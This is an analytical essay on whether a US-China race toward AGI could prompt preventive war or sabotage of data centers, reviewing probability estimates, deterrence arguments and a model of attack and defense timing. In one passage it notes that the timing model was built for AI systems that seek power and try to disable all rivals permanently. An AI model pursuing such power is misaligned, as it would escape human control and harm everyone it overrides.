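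The right description depends on how dangerous racing is. In the invented example below, each state gets 50 if both hold back. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 10. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance of disaster | Race while the rival holds back | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
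|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 50 | 38.5 | 7 |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 22 | 4 |

If the chance of disaster is 30%, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, a state prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will too, but it may still race if it isn't sure, because holding back alone is the worst outcome. In this example, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 50%.

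Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and benefits. In practice, one might think it was in a trust dilemma while the other thought the benefits of winning justified a race. Inspections could help with the first government but would have to be backed by penalties for the second.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much more doubtful that outsiders can tell military AI from civilian AI. Both could be right, since a giant training project may be easy to spot even if nobody can tell what the finished system will do.

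The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who already believe that superintelligence would be decisive. It does not show that Chinese or Russian leaders believe this, and leaders who don't would have little reason to start a war.

### Why a war may still be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine the variables that create pressure for preventive action and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues, so this conclusion is a judgment about politics and does not depend on AI stalling.

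They also find that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve it than other states are to start one to prevent such a monopoly. This reverses the five-premise argument, but it fits the history of nuclear programs, in which the stronger state was usually the one that attacked or considered attacking.

A hypothetical example suggests why a state might not attack a rival that leads in AI. Suppose the state thinks the rival's AI program has a 30% chance of making the rival dominant, which would do the state 100 units of harm. A strike with a 40% chance of stopping the program would prevent 12 units of harm on average. If the strike would also start a war with a nuclear-armed rival, and that war would do 40 units of harm, the state does better to wait.

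Now suppose the rival finishes the program and has AGI to itself. It knows what AGI can do, and expects to lose 50 if another state gets it too. With AGI's help, its own strike has an 80% chance of success, so it would prevent a loss of 40 on average. If AGI also reduces the expected loss from war to 15, the rival has reason to attack.

A state with a monopoly on AGI might hold back from attacking its rivals, as the United States did when it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb. It could also try to slow them by denying them chips or quietly sabotaging their work, which would be less dangerous than a war.

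Leaders' beliefs matter in both situations. In discussing the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the newsletter Import AI argues that telling officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also convince them that a rival's program is worth attacking.

An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* gives some support to this worry. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting reward to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive American response. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. So officials may react differently if they learn about AI's risks as well as its power. But participants in an exercise can recommend aggression more easily than leaders can order it.

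### How likely is sabotage?

Delaney reviewed the arguments for MAIM alongside criticism from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. The RAND critics included Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Delaney then estimated the chance of each step in the argument:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. This would mean either the end of Communist Party rule or the end of China as a great power.
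- If it does, there is about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
- If it does that too, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM is correct as a prediction. The same numbers also give probabilities for the other outcomes.

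| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a serious delay | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of war. Even in the 17% case, the most dangerous one, China might cause the delay entirely through cyberattacks, and the United States might respond by improving its security. Delaney can therefore expect more sabotage than many critics do and still agree with Burdette and Demelash that war is unlikely.

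The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each one by ten percentage points would increase the result from 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%. The steps also affect one another. China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully, and the United States may not race openly if it expects China to act.

For simplicity, Delaney treats China as the only attacker, but adds that Russia may have more reason to attack because it has little hope of competing in AI. When there are several rivals, China might leave the sabotage to Russia (buck-passing). The United States might also blame China for an attack that Russia carried out.

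### A proposal to bomb data centers?

The idea reached a wider public after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on August 27, 2026. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the report as a call for air strikes.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes nine recommendations, none of which is to attack China. The closest is for the United States to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The report also recommends better ways to track progress toward AGI and diplomatic channels with China to discuss it.

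Stokes discusses attacks among other options. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, he writes that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that missiles and bombs are "the final option" and carry the greatest risk of escalation. One passage refers to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", so it may describe what either country could do if it fell behind.

The headlines were therefore exaggerated, but Stokes did want the government to take the option seriously. At an online event on September 3, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that it would be extremely reckless to strike data centers over their possible future uses.

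Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the idea could become official policy because people move between CNAS and the government. It also took Stokes's remark about working backward from science to policy as an admission that he had set out to influence policy. Stokes had been comparing AI with the way officials once learned about nuclear weapons.

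The episode is a small example of the security dilemma. Chinese readers can reasonably see a study of possible attacks as evidence of what the United States might do, even though American analysts may see it as prudent planning. But we can't infer from a newspaper comment how the Chinese government would respond to a real plan, and Presidents Trump and Xi were still due to discuss AI governance in Washington later that month.

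### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would have to do this to be decisive. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it could not. He points out that the defender has countermeasures available and that nobody could test a disarming attack under real conditions before launching it. He concludes that even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

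Delaney also thinks that an early superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a country's nuclear weapons. It might, for example, send tiny drones to block missile launchers, but the drones would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads could survive, and the country would be likely to use them.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* applies similar reasoning to the United States, arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat because American nuclear weapons keep the country secure. If this is right, China and Russia should also be able to tolerate an American lead, provided they trust their own nuclear forces. China may be less confident in its forces because it has fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

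Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that what leaders believe matters more than whether Fearon is right. A government might attack a rival because it wrongly thought the rival was about to make its missiles useless. Brundage, another contributor, warns that such a government might feel it had to strike first. But the attacker would have to believe that the United States, whose nuclear forces still worked, would not retaliate. Leaders who fear losing their own deterrent have good reason to take the threat of retaliation seriously.

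A leading state might also decide that its dominance was not worth using. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to win any conflict from one large enough to win at almost no cost. A country with only the first could still lose cities if a few enemy warheads survived. It might gain more by trading with its rivals and developing its own economy. Rivals who expected this restraint would have less to fear, although they could not be sure later leaders would make the same choice.

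### Would rivals notice in time?

China can probably follow American AI research closely. Delaney expects China to have capable spies and doubts that American companies can keep them out. But China could learn how an American system works and still not recognize the threat to the balance of power, because many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

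Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government. But China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the main goal and might never do so. This makes an early Chinese attack less likely, but it could also mean that Chinese leaders become alarmed suddenly and late.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of a first nuclear test. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together. If so, a government waiting until its rival is on the verge of AGI might not know when to act.

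The United States could also expand its computing power in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it still has reason to be careful. China could also begin with minor sabotage to signal its limits to the United States.

The danger depends on the speed of progress. If a breakthrough gives one country superintelligence within days, its rivals may have no time to react. If progress takes decades, they can probably keep up, so no decisive lead appears. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A transition of roughly that length would create a window of vulnerability.

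### Would sabotage work?

The chips used to train advanced AI are concentrated in a limited number of large data centers, which makes them easy targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf with missiles. Iran was already under attack, so the strike doesn't show that a lead in AI would provoke a preventive attack. It is evidence that missiles can damage data centers, but not that they can stop an AI program, because a company can keep copies of its software elsewhere and rent or build other computers.

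Delaney notes that the United States could move its AI work to hardened underground sites or spread it among many locations. Frelinger and Mueller want it to build this kind of resilience for other reasons too. But this would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime. China could also plant malicious code in American systems, or just claim that it had. The American government might then hesitate to trust its best AI with military tasks, even if the code did not exist.

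When the AI race is close, successful sabotage could reverse the lead. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and a Chinese attack delays its program by six months. If the Chinese program continues as before, China will be three months ahead, and the United States will have its own reason for sabotage. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own. A Chinese government worried enough to attack might therefore also offer to slow its own program.

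This possibility is central to the hopeful version of MAIM, in which sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown that both sides can verify. In the less hopeful version, each attack leads to another. Delaney thinks whether a standoff could last for years would depend on verification, since neither country would keep its promise to slow down if it suspected the other of continuing in secret.

### How large is the lead today?

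China is close behind in publicly available models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that matter most for an attack. These comparisons cover only public models, so the true gap may differ.

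The gap in computing power looks much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not the countries' total computing power.

China therefore has some reason to think it can keep up. Delaney argues that this expectation makes an attack less attractive, especially if China can steal the best American models. But a stolen model is less useful to a country that can run fewer copies of it. If AI begins to do most AI research, the country with more computers may also improve its models faster, and a lead of a few months could grow quickly.

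Even a large lead in AI models might not bring a large lead in power. As Stokes points out, a country would have to use AGI for valuable tasks, at a reasonable cost, before it gained wealth or influence. It might build better weapons or grow faster, but it might also lose control of its systems or suffer political upheaval at home, in which case being first would weaken it.

### Attack, defense and lag times

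Whether a short lead could become permanent depends on how quickly the leader can use it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model in which the leader wants to disable everyone else permanently and the second actor wants to prepare a defense first. Their model is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same reasoning can apply to states.

Let *AT* be the time the leader needs to prepare its attack, *DT* the time the follower needs to prepare a defense, and *LT* the lag between them. The leader ends up alone if

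*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If the follower is 90 days behind and needs 30 days to prepare its defense, the leader has 120 days to attack. A follower that prepares as quickly as the leader still loses, because it starts later.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one of their examples, attack and defense take days and the lag is probably months, which gives the leader at least a 92% chance of ending up alone. In another, the attack takes about 30 units of time, the lag is about 15 and the defense about 3, and the leader's chance of ending up alone is 0.3%.

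The length of the lag can matter a lot between these extremes. Suppose the attack takes about 120 days, with a standard deviation of 30 days, and the defense takes about 30 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Suppose the lag also has a standard deviation of 30 days.

| Average lag | Chance that the leader ends up alone |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 50% |
| 180 days | 98% |

These figures are invented, and if an attack took two years, all three lags would be harmless. But the table may help explain why people can agree that the United States is a few months ahead and disagree about how dangerous that is.

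Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will probably take less time to prepare than defenses, and less time than the lag. They rely partly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, in which growing investment helps attackers first and defenders later. But governments would probably invest heavily in response to a threat this large, which could shift the advantage to defenders. Having more serious AI developers would also shorten the lag.

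The model fits nuclear powers less well because it assumes that the follower has no defense when the race begins. China and Russia already have nuclear weapons. If those weapons would survive an attack, the follower has a defense from the start, and a lead of several months does not let the leader disable it.

The model also leaves out preventive attack. The time an AI takes to become powerful enough to attack cancels out, because both sides go through that stage and the follower can use its time only to prepare a defense. If the follower could sabotage the leader during this stage, a longer stage would give it more opportunities. The leader also has a deadline, because it has to attack before the follower's defense is ready. Burdette and Demelash consider this pressure to preserve a monopoly the more likely cause of war.

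Neither country has much reason to bomb the other's data centers today, because the public lead is only a few months and both countries' nuclear forces still work. Both have strong reasons to spy on each other, and quiet sabotage is much more plausible than war. That could change if AI research sped up enough to turn a lead of months into a much larger one, or if either government came to doubt that its missiles would survive an attack.
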